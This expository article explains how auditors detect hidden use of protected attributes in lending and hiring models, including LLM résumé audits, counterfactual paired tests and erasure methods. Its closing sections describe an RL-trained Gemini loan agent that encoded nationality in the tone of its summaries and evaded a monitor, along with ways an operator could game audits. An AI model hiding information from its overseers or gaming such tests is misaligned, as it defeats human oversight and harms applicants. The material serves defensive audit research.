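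None of this proves that the models inferred ethnicity and then acted on it. A robotics club, for example, might suggest technical ability as well as gender. To address this, Tan and colleagues ran a small counterfactual test of four models with résumés that differed from the neutral version only in the languages listed. The Chinese version had the highest win rate with all four, though the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from less than 1 point to 13. None of the jobs required a particular language, but a model might still count Mandarin as a useful skill in a city where three-quarters of residents are Chinese. The test therefore cannot separate a preference for Mandarin from a preference for Chinese applicants, though a gap is still a good reason to investigate a model.

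### A signal in the choice of synonyms

The details in the Singapore résumés would be obvious to a local recruiter. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) found a much subtler signal that the language models themselves had introduced. They combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. Several language models then wrote a German résumé from each of the 1,200 combinations, so for any one profile, only the name in the input varied.

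The researchers then removed the names and personal details and neutralised gendered words. *Beraterin* (female consultant) became *Berater*, and *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) became a single combined form. They trained a logistic regression to predict the gender of the removed name from how often each remaining word appeared.

| Model that wrote the résumés | AUC for gender | AUC for ethnicity |
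|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.754 | 0.503 |

The most useful word for recovering gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which all three models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used *Fachmann* or its female form *Fachfrau*, which the cleaning had merged, while Gemini more often used *Profi*. The models seem to have used inclusive language more often with female names, which revealed the gender they had been given. The cleaning missed this pattern because each word is harmless on its own.

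An operator could merge these synonyms too, but would have to repeat the test to find out what else remained. The low figures for ethnicity apply only to a simple decoder that counts single words. A decoder that considered phrases might do better, although 30 profiles would be a small training sample. Leininger and colleagues add that being able to recover gender from a résumé is not evidence of discriminatory hiring. They did not test whether any recruiter, human or machine, would treat the résumés differently.

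### Removing everything that predicts the attribute

An operator could respond to such leaks by removing everything that helps predict the attribute. Where the groups differ in the outcome of interest, this necessarily reduces accuracy, because decisions that reveal nothing about group must approve both groups at the same rate. In the two-postcode example, 80 percent of A and 50 percent of B are good risks, so even a lender with perfect foresight would have to make at least 150 mistakes in 1,000 decisions to equalise the rates, and its accuracy could not exceed 85 percent.

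Linear erasure has a related cost. Suppose a score averages *x* for good risks and *y* for bad risks, whichever group they belong to. The groups' overall averages are

0.8*x* + 0.2*y* for A and 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* for B,

which differ by 0.3(*x* − *y*). Erasure makes the two averages equal, so *x* must equal *y*, and the score no longer separates good risks from bad on average. He and colleagues prove the general version. If a linear score remains informative after erasure, its averages must differ by group among people with the same outcome, and so it still reveals something about group. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also found that low leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage among people with the same outcome.

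He and colleagues measured both effects on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. LEACE reduced a linear model's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and the model became worse at detecting the condition in treated patients than in untreated ones. A small neural network's AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. But predictors given the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure.

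The researchers then changed the formula to remove only the average differences within each diagnosis. The linear model's performance recovered to 0.865, and the tube was no easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. This is a sensible compromise if the operator is allowed to use whatever the outcome reveals about the attribute. Such use is harder to accept with lending records that may reflect past discrimination.

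An employer that deleted every mention of languages, activities and hobbies would hide more about applicants' ethnicity and gender, but would also lose legitimate evidence of their skills.

Even an operator who accepts these drawbacks may leave the attribute readable to a decoder that nobody tried. Ordinary predictors would find nothing in the encrypted postcode column, but a model whose weights contained the key could still use postcode in lending decisions. If a system wasn't trained against the test, nothing in its training rewards scrambling a useful feature, so when several strong predictors fail on a large sample, little usable information probably remains. The same failure is much weaker evidence if the system was trained against the test. Even without a cipher, the encoder for tweets produced a representation from which its own adversary couldn't recover the attribute but other adversaries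 could.

An auditor should keep some predictors secret from the operator and train them only after the system is final. Collecting the data or text independently is also safer, because an operator that knows about the audit could submit a cleaner version than the one it uses. With white-box access, the auditor can test the activations at every layer, since a model that decodes a hidden postcode may hold it in readable form somewhere before the decision. If the auditor suspects a code but cannot break it, they can instead measure the steganographic gap. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) defines this gap by comparing how much a message helps a reader who has the code with how much it helps a similar reader who lacks it.

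## Counterfactual tests: changing the attribute and watching the decision

In a counterfactual test, an auditor changes the forbidden attribute, or a signal of it, while holding everything else fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. This requires only black-box access, and the auditor doesn't have to estimate anyone's group because the auditor chooses which signal each application carries. The method fits the legal idea of disparate treatment better than a comparison of group rates does, since it tests whether the decision-maker treats people differently because of the attribute.

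### From paired testers to random names

Housing investigators have run such tests with people since the 1970s. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports on more than 8,000 tests in 28 US metropolitan areas. In each test, two people of the same sex and similar age, one white and the other Black, Hispanic or Asian, asked about the same advertised home. Both presented themselves as well qualified, and each separately recorded what the agent told and showed them. Black testers learned of 11.4 percent fewer homes than their white partners when asking to rent, and 17 percent fewer when asking to buy.

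A single pair proves little. In one test, an agent showed a white tester a two-bedroom flat, then told a Hispanic tester two hours later that nothing was available. The agent may have discriminated, or someone may have taken the flat in between. In about half of all renters' visits, the agent told one tester about more homes than the other, and sometimes the minority tester heard about more. Turner and colleagues therefore emphasise the net difference, which is the share of tests that favoured the white tester minus the share that favoured the minority tester. Random differences tend to cancel out, but so does discrimination in opposite directions, so they treat the net difference as a lower bound on discrimination.

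Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided mismatched testers by sending résumés instead of people. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, usually two stronger and two weaker ones for each job. At each level of quality, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. A white name raised the chance of a callback by about as much as eight more years of experience.

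In the Boston mortgage study, some unrecorded fact about the applicants might have explained the gap. The résumé experiment avoids this problem by assigning names at random. The same résumé sometimes carried a Black name and sometimes a white one, so the two sets of résumés were alike on average, and a gap too large to be chance must have come from the names. This result describes the average employer in the experiment, but it does not show which employers discriminated or what they inferred from the names.

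Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned postal addresses at random. Applicants with addresses in richer, better-educated or whiter neighbourhoods got more callbacks, so employers were responding to the address. But these qualities tend to go together, so the result does not show that employers used the address as a proxy for race.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

An auditor can submit the same application to a model twice, changing only the name. For example, the auditor could submit each of 200 loan applications once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B.

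| | B version approved | B version refused |
|---|---|---|
| A version approved | 120 | 21 |
| A version refused | 9 | 50 |

In 170 pairs the two decisions match, so they reveal nothing about which name the model favours. If the model favoured neither, the other 30 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With *b* pairs that favour A and *c* that favour B, the statistic is

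χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|21 − 9| − 1)² / 30 = 4.03.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, so this result is barely significant. The approval rates are 70.5 percent for the A versions and 64.5 percent for the B versions. If the auditor had treated these as two unrelated samples, the usual test for a difference in rates would have given a *z* of 1.28, well short of significance. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes variation between applicants.

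However, the test detects only a net difference between the groups. If the 30 pairs had split 15 to 15, the statistic would have been close to zero, even though changing the name had changed 30 decisions. That result could come from a lender that penalises members of B who want mortgages and favours those who want car loans, or from a model that reacts erratically to names in general. The auditor can distinguish these explanations by analysing each kind of loan separately and by also running pairs in which both names belong to the same group.

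### Letting a language model choose what to test

An auditor who writes the pairs by hand can test only the attributes they think of. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the process for language models that explain their decisions, looking for factors that change a model's decisions but that the model does not cite as reasons. They tested seven models on three tasks: hiring, lending and university admissions.

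1. **Hypotheses.** A program groups similar applications into ten clusters and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and lists features that might affect a decision. It never sees the audited model's answers, so it cannot simply pick out chance patterns in them.
2. **Paired edits.** For each feature, another language model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes or reverses it. A third model checks for unintended changes. This check eliminated 42 percent of the proposed features.
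3. **Decisions.** The audited model decides on both versions, and McNemar's test compares the pairs whose decisions differ. Testing begins with a small sample, which doubles at each stage, and the program drops unpromising features early.
4. **Correction for many tests.** If 100 features had no effect, a 5 percent threshold would still flag about five of them. The method therefore divides the threshold by the number of features, a step known as the Bonferroni correction. With 100 features, each has to reach 0.05 percent.
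5. **Citation check.** A language model reads the reasoning behind the decisions that flipped. If more than 30 percent of those responses cite the feature as a reason, the program drops it, because anyone reading the reasoning could have found it.

In one lending test, the two versions of each application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. Its responses mentioned religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair where the decision flipped, the model treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and treated the same debts as outweighed by good credit in the other.

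In another test, the same model evaluated a loan application from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. It rejected the version that described him as Caucasian, citing the income as a possible sign of fraud, but approved the version that described him as African American, citing the same income as a strength. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

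Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions that a feature causes, and leave others to judge whether the shift is unfair. The term therefore includes the preference some models showed for formal writing in loan applications. All 22 of the unstated gender effects favoured women, and all 21 of the racial and ethnic effects favoured minorities. These 43 results overlap because the method often tested the same attribute in several ways, such as by changing a pronoun or a first name.

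About a third of the reported effects have confidence intervals that include zero. This weakness is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers computed the intervals with a formula for unrelated samples, which loses the benefit of pairing just as the *z* of 1.28 did. Better evidence for the method comes from 40 cases in which they instructed a model to apply a bias without mentioning the bias in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of these biases and got the direction right every time.

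The method could also miss proxies because it tests only features that a language model can think of and describe. A language model would be unlikely to propose a weighted sum of 165 browsing habits. The citation check also cannot tell when a model is citing a proxy. If a model's stated reason for refusing someone were a hobby associated with group B, the check would record no mention of group.

### Why audits disagree about who benefits

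Résumé audits of language models have become more common, partly because employers now use them to screen applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. Three audits published that month or later reached different conclusions.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) had 14 models decide whether to call back applicants for real job postings, using pairs of profiles that differed only in name. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) also changed only names, but had five models rate, accept or rank people in hiring, lending and medical triage. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries from twelve versions of each résumé,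 covering men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording as well as names.

| Audit | Size | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, June | 24,024 Black-white pairs and 48,048 male-female pairs per model | One model favoured white names by 2.12 points; nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01; four showed no clear gap | One of 13 models favoured men by 1.92 points; ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80; two showed no clear gap |
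| Vohra and Ravikiran, September | 40,726 requests | None of 36 planned comparisons by race or sex remained significant after correction | (as for race) |
| Keita and colleagues, November | 2,484 résumés, or up to 14,904 male-female pairs per model and prompt | Differences varied by model | Every model estimated higher salaries for men, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model in the June audit that favoured white names and men. Its decisions differed within 1,396 Black-white pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443, for a McNemar statistic of about 186. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models. The gaps are well measured, but the trend depends on this one older model.

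Audits can also disagree because they measure different outputs. A model could prefer women when choosing whom to interview and still suggest lower salaries for them. Keita and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this might explain why their results differ from those of Karvonen and Marks, who found that women were favoured in their hiring tests.

The result of a counterfactual test also depends on which signals of the attribute are changed. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns separately from descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". With the wording fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimated salary in three models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to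 three fifths of the salary gap. The gendered wording accounted for the rest, so an audit that changed only names would have missed much of the gap.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared signals more systematically. It used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, salary and legal advice, signalled the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how each signal shifted the answers. The shifts for Black and white users under the same signal had an average correlation of 0.98, while the shifts for the same group under different kinds of signal had a correlation of only 0.66. The kind of signal therefore affected the answers more than the group did. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users under some signals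 and white users under others.

The format of the question is another possible cause. Earlier work on charity appeals found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them singly but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. In their rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any effect of race or sex. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could easily have mistaken this order effect for racial bias.

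### What a name signals

A name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were reacting to class by using birth records, which gave the share of mothers with a high-school education for each first name. If they were, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. The correlation was slightly negative in all four combinations of race and sex. But each combination had at most nine names and none of the correlations was significant, so this is only modest evidence against the class explanation. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make decisions about people, cites research showing that the racial signal varies from name to name and overlaps with socioeconomic status.

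An employer who infers poverty from a Black-sounding name still disadvantages Black applicants, so the result would be harmful even if class explained it. But the class explanation affects what the auditor can claim. Using several names for each combination of race and class would help separate the effect of race from that of class.

A name may also signal too little. Keita and colleagues asked four models which group each version of a résumé was meant to represent. The models were right at least 98.5 percent of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8 percent for white versions, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. In the housing tests, minority testers whose ethnicity was easier to identify faced more discrimination. If a model's decisions do not change with the name, the auditor should check whether the model could identify the group from the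 name before concluding that it does not use race.

### No single input to flip

The two-postcode lender would pass a name test because its model does not take names as input. A name test can therefore miss proxy use entirely, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

Free text has a similar problem. Changing the name on a résumé leaves the other clues in place, and in the Singapore résumés a list of languages was enough to reveal ethnicity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that nine language models could infer identity from the prose of résumés that contained no identifying details. Changing one clue can also create an odd combination that the model may react to, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia in one of the automated lending tests.

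If a proxy consists of many weak features, changing them one at a time reveals almost nothing. Suppose a lender's model adds up the 165 features from the earlier example and approves anyone above the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Like the postcode rule, it approves 90 percent of A and 10 percent of B. If an auditor shifts one feature by the average difference between the groups on that feature, about three decisions in 1,000 change. McNemar's statistic for three changes in the same direction is only 1.33. If the auditor shifts all 165 features together, about 800 decisions in 1,000 change.

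To change all the features realistically, the auditor has to know how they differ between the groups. The auditor can avoid this by testing the system on real applications instead of edited copies. These come from members of A and B who match on everything the lender may legitimately consider, such as income and repayment history, and the auditor leaves their other features as they are. This can expose a proxy that nobody has identified. But it requires group data, and the matched applicants may still differ in some legitimate way that the auditor did not record, as the bankers argued in Boston.

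### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and co-authors proposed another solution in their 2017 paper *Counterfactual Fairness*. The analyst changes a person's group in a causal model and lets everything that depends on group change with it. For someone in group A with features *x*, the decision *D* is counterfactually fair if, for either decision *d*,

P(*D*<sub>*G*←A</sub> = *d* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) = P(*D*<sub>*G*←B</sub> = *d* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A).

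Here *D*<sub>*G*←B</sub> is the decision this person would have received as a member of B. To calculate it, the analyst uses the person's data to infer background facts that group membership does not affect. The analyst then sets group to B, recalculates the features that depend on group membership, and runs the decision rule on the result. A model that uses only features unaffected by group membership satisfies the definition automatically, though a lender may have few such features.

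For the two-postcode lender, the analyst has to assume where each applicant would live if they belonged to the other group. The table gives three assumptions, all of which fit the town's records exactly.

| Assumption about residents | Decisions that would change | Would a refused member of A be approved as a member of B? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% would live among their own group whichever group they belonged to, and 10% never would | 100% | Always |
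| Where someone would live as a member of A is unrelated to where they would live as a member of B | 82% | 10% of the time |
| 10% would live in the North and 10% in the South whatever their group, and the rest would move | 80% | Never |

The lender fails the test under all three assumptions. But an auditor cannot tell from the data what would have happened to any one applicant in the other group, because the records place each applicant in only one group. An auditor who accepts the causal diagram can be more confident about the population, because under all three assumptions the approval rate would be 90 percent if everyone belonged to A and 10 percent if everyone belonged to B.

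### Can race vary while all else stays fixed?

Some lawyers and philosophers object to the whole idea of changing race and holding everything else constant. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues as follows:

1. The counterfactual model defines discrimination as the effect of changing someone's race while they remain otherwise identical.
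2. This makes sense only if race is separable from the person's other characteristics.
3. Race is a social category that slavery, segregation and other institutions created, and it shapes what a person's other characteristics mean.
4. There is therefore no otherwise identical person of another race. An experiment that changes a name changes only a sign of race.

Membership of a Black students' association means something different on Greg Baker's résumé than on Jamal Jones's, even if the words are the same. Kohler-Hausmann adds that calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so measuring cause and effect cannot settle whether an act is discriminatory without an account of what the racial category is and a moral theory of fair treatment. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) describes the same objection to a formulation by Judea Pearl, a pioneer of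 causal modelling, in which the central question is whether an employer would have treated an employee of another race the same way, with everything else equal.

The usual reply is that the experiment needs to change only the decision-maker's perception of race. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists this among the main responses, along with treating race as a cluster of components that an experimenter can change separately. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say the perception view predominates in causal inference, but question whether it captures what the law means by disparate treatment.

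For an audit of a model, this reply supports a narrow claim. The model receives only the application, so an auditor who changes one name knows exactly how the input has changed. If the decisions shift systematically, they depend on the name. Whether that dependence amounts to racial discrimination is a separate question, on which the objection seems right.

The objection is more damaging to counterfactual fairness, which requires the analyst to change a person's race itself and work out how their life would have differed. A later refinement, like the resolving variables of Kilbertus and colleagues, allows any influence of race that takes a route the analyst accepts as fair. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) suggests that this approach might, in theory, answer Kohler-Hausmann by taking account of how institutions shape people's lives. But the answer would still depend on the analyst's judgement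 about which routes are fair.

### If the auditee recognises the pair

Matched applications are easy to recognise as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models sets of four identical applications under names typical of four racial groups. The models ranked all four equally every time. When asked an open question about the purpose of such requests, the models described a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The models also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a preference. They also do not show how the models treat candidates who differ in quality. When the researchers varied the candidates' qualifications to disguise the test, the models ranked them and described the request as a fairness test only 2 percent of the time.

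An operator could exploit the similarity between paired applications by programming its software to store each application without the name and repeat the earlier decision whenever a matching one arrived. Both applications in every pair would then receive the same decision, even if names affected the decisions about real applicants. To prevent this, the auditor can do what Bertrand and Mullainathan did and send distinct applications with names assigned at random. This requires a larger sample. In the earlier example, the auditor submitted 200 applications twice. Detecting the same six-point gap without pairs would take more than 900 separate applications.

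Random assignment does not help if the system recognises the test material. Gao and colleagues took their names from published lists, and Vohra and Ravikiran used publicly available profiles. Either source could have been in a model's training data. New names and recently collected applications are safer.

Disguising test applications also does not help if the operator has trained its model to ignore names. The operator can generate many pairs of applications that differ only in name and penalise the model whenever its decision changes within a pair. The resulting model may pass any name test, and ignore names in real applications too, but still respond to dialect, languages or postcode. An auditor should therefore vary several kinds of signal, including some that the operator does not expect.

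## Hidden encoding: when a system learns to conceal the attribute

A model that writes text can pass a forbidden attribute from one stage of its work to the next without naming it. In one experiment, a loan agent that was supposed to leave nationality out of its summaries learned to convey it through their tone. A monitor read every summary and found almost nothing wrong. A test for secret codes could have missed the problem too, because any reader can understand a favourable or unfavourable tone.

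### The prisoners and the warden

Steganography means hiding information in an ordinary-looking message so that an observer does not notice it. In the 1980s the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described what became the standard version of the problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only by letters that a warden reads. The warden will deliver a letter only if its contents seem open and harmless, so the prisoners cannot use an obvious cipher and have to hide their plan in letters that appear to be about something else.

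Steganography can also help the authorities. According to *On the limits of steganography*, Margaret Thatcher was apparently so annoyed by leaks in the 1980s that she had ministers' word processors encode their owners' identities in the spaces between words. The same paper assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that the warden knows which method the prisoners use, so their only protection is a shared secret key.

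Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured the security of a scheme by how far its messages depart from ordinary ones. If ordinary messages follow the distribution *P*<sub>C</sub> and messages with hidden content follow *P*<sub>S</sub>, the measure is their relative entropy,

*D*(*P*<sub>C</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>S</sub>) = Σ *P*<sub>C</sub>(*m*) log<sub>2</sub> [*P*<sub>C</sub>(*m*) / *P*<sub>S</sub>(*m*)],

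where the sum runs over every possible message *m*. A scheme is ε-secure if the relative entropy is less than ε. It is perfectly secure if the relative entropy is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose that half of a lender's ordinary summaries begin "The applicant" and half begin "This applicant". If summaries with hidden content use the first opening 60 percent of the time, the relative entropy is about 0.03 bits. A warden shown one summary that is equally likely to be ordinary or to have hidden content could guess correctly only 55 percent of the time. But the code would be obvious over 1,000 summaries with hidden content, because about 600 would use the first opening instead of the expected 500, a difference of more than six standard deviations.

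Now suppose the writer uses "The applicant" for everyone in group A and "This applicant" for everyone in group B, and the groups are equally common. Each opening still appears half the time. If applicants arrive in random order, the coded summaries look exactly like ordinary ones, however many are collected. A test that inspects only the messages can find hidden content only if that content makes some messages more or less common than usual, so it cannot detect a *perfectly secure* scheme. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states the general rule that a scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it pairs secrets with messages without changing the overall frequency of any message.

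An auditor who knew each applicant's group would easily spot this code, because the opening predicts group perfectly. With a secret key, as in the earlier example of the encrypted postcode column, the writer could hide the code from that auditor too. The auditor would then have to examine how the reader uses the message.

Perfect security is demanding, and a weaker standard is often enough in practice. In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn required only that no observer with limited computing power can tell hidden messages from ordinary ones. They proved that such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes that these functions exist. The result also covers wardens who alter the letters to disrupt hidden messages.

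### A loan agent that writes to itself

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a lending task in which using nationality would help a system predict the label. They generated applications with an age, gender, income, expenses, education and occupation. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30 percent of the labels. They then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. As a result, comparing income with expenses gave the assigned label 70 percent of the time, while nationality always matched it.

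The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, handled each application in two steps:

1. **Summary.** It read the application and wrote a summary of the factors relevant to the decision. A separate copy of Gemini served as the monitor and rated the summary from 0, for no reference to nationality, to 10, for open use of nationality to guide the decision. Indirect allusions counted too. The agent lost a tenth of a point for each point on this scale.
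2. **Decision.** It accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only its own summary, without the original application. It gained 1 point if the decision matched the label and lost 1 point if it did not.

The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward for a later step also affects how earlier steps are trained. A summary that led to a correct decision therefore became more likely, even if the monitor did not assess what made it useful.

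In five training runs with different random seeds, the agent soon stopped triggering the monitor, with penalties below 0.002 on a scale that went up to 1. Yet it still matched the labels much more often than cash flow alone would allow.

The agent conveyed nationality by describing the same facts more or less favourably. One applicant was a 38-year-old teacher who earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent wrote that the loan was small compared with her income and that teaching was a stable profession. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the agent stressed how little money she had left over and suggested checking her employment history. In other unfavourable summaries, it focused on missing information, such as a credit history, although no application included one.

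A human supervisor reading one of these summaries would have had little reason to object, since the teacher did have almost nothing left over and did have a stable job. The bias was in which of these facts the agent stressed, and the researchers could see it only by comparing summaries of otherwise identical applicants.

### Two tests that exposed it

The researchers knew how well an honest agent could do. If it always followed cash flow, it would be right 70 percent of the time and wrong 30 percent of the time, for an average reward of

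0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, so it must have been using something else. Chance is an unlikely explanation on a large sample. Over 1,000 applications, the standard error of an honest agent's average is about 0.03, so even a score of 0.5 would be more than three standard errors too high.

For this performance-ceiling test, the auditor needs only the agent's score and the highest score possible without the forbidden attribute, not access to the model or its summaries. In the experiment, the researchers knew the exact ceiling because they had made the data. With real loans, nobody knows how accurately the permitted information can predict repayment. An auditor could train a strong model on that information and treat its score as the ceiling, but an honest lender might exceed that estimate with a better model. The permitted information may also contain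 proxies, which would raise the estimate and let a dishonest lender stay below it. An agent can also exceed the ceiling by memorising its training data, so the auditor should score it on new applications.

The ceiling also depends on what the auditor measures. Without information about group, the two-postcode lender could do no better than approve everyone. Its postcode rule is slightly less accurate than approving everyone, so it passes a ceiling test based on accuracy. But the rule earns much more profit, so it fails a test based on profit. An auditor should therefore measure whatever the system's training rewarded, and should not treat a score below the ceiling as evidence that the system does not use group.

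The other test was counterfactual. The researchers changed the nationality in each application, kept everything else the same, including the correct label, and let the agent write a new summary and decide again. An agent that used only cash flow would score 0.4 both times, while one that used only nationality would fall from 1 to −1. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, which shows that nationality was causing some of its decisions.

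For this test to work, the auditor has to change the application rather than the summary, because the summary does not mention nationality. An auditor who examined only the decision step would find a model that never receives the applicant's nationality, just as an auditor of the masked lender would find a model that receives only a "pre-screened" result. The test therefore requires black-box access to the whole process, from application to decision.

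### The agent did not need the monitor's pressure

A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor's penalty did not teach the agent to hide what it was doing. The researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent gained points for discussing nationality. It still left nationality out of its summaries and conveyed it through their tone.

Farquhar and colleagues think this happened because Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before they trained it. The summaries it was inclined to write differed in tone in useful ways, and the reward for correct decisions favoured those differences. Although this agent was an optimizer trained against the test, it behaved much like an indifferent optimizer that happened to have a habit of leaving nationality out.

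Because the concealment was accidental, an operator who tried to prevent it by removing the monitor's penalty from training could still end up with the same agent. In the same paper, Farquhar and colleagues warn more broadly that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The experiment is weaker evidence for this warning because the concealment in the loan task appeared even when the monitor was rewarding openness. The warning is still plausible, and the lender that trained its model to avoid flags on single features shows how it could come true.

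### Training each step on its own

The agent learned to slant its summaries because the reward for the decision also reinforced the summary. Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is to cut that connection. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its action at step *i* to maximise the expected value of

*r*<sub>*i*</sub> + γ*r*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>*i*+2</sub> + …,

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the reward at that step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Under myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, the agent maximises only

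*r*<sup>I</sup><sub>*i*</sub> + *r*<sup>A</sup><sub>*i*</sub>.

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and *r*<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

In the loan task, this meant training the summary step on the monitor's score alone and the decision step on whether the decision matched the label. The agent received the same feedback as before, but a correct decision no longer reinforced the summary that had led to it. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, the most it could earn without using nationality, and its score barely changed when the researchers altered the applicants' nationalities.

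MONA usually lowers performance, because an agent that ignores later rewards tends to collect fewer of them. In this task, the agent lost only reward that it should not have been earning. In other tasks, it could lose useful performance, because it cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring would be enough.

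MONA also prevents only multi-step strategies. If the agent had read the application and made the decision in a single step, using nationality would have earned an immediate reward, and training with MONA would have reinforced it. MONA does not stop the decision step from exploiting an existing bias either. If Gemini's summaries had been noticeably more favourable to Welsh applicants before training, the decision step could have learned to rely on that difference. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour.

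The approval must also not depend on results. In a further experiment, the researchers judged each summary by whether a frozen copy of the model, which training did not change, made the correct decision when given it. This rewarded summaries that conveyed nationality, since those led to more correct decisions, even though the method seems a sensible way to measure usefulness. The agent again put nationality into the tone, the frozen copy followed the tone, and the counterfactual test again showed that nationality affected the decisions.

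A human overseer could make the same mistake by delegating the judgement. If traders in a prediction market bet on the reward each summary would lead to, they might notice the slant and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. The overseer has to judge whether each summary seems good as a summary, even though this will sometimes predict results less accurately.

### Measuring a secret code

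Researchers cannot use Cachin's definition to tell whether a language model such as the loan agent has invented a secret code, because the definition requires a sample of ordinary messages known to contain nothing hidden. Anwar and colleagues point out that nobody has such a sample. To collect one, researchers would first have to know which of a model's texts are free of codes, and ordinary writing varies a good deal from one model to another.

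Their steganographic gap instead compares a receiver, who may know a code, with a sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability who does not. Both attempt the same audit task, such as predicting a loan decision, with and without the message. For an audit task with correct answer *Y*, background information *X* and message *Z*, the message's value to a reader is

*I* = *U*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − *U*(*Y* | *X*),

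where *U* is the best score the reader can achieve, for example its accuracy. This extends the idea of usable information from log-probabilities to any score the auditor cares about. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' gains:

Δ = *I*<sub>receiver</sub> − *I*<sub>sentinel</sub>.

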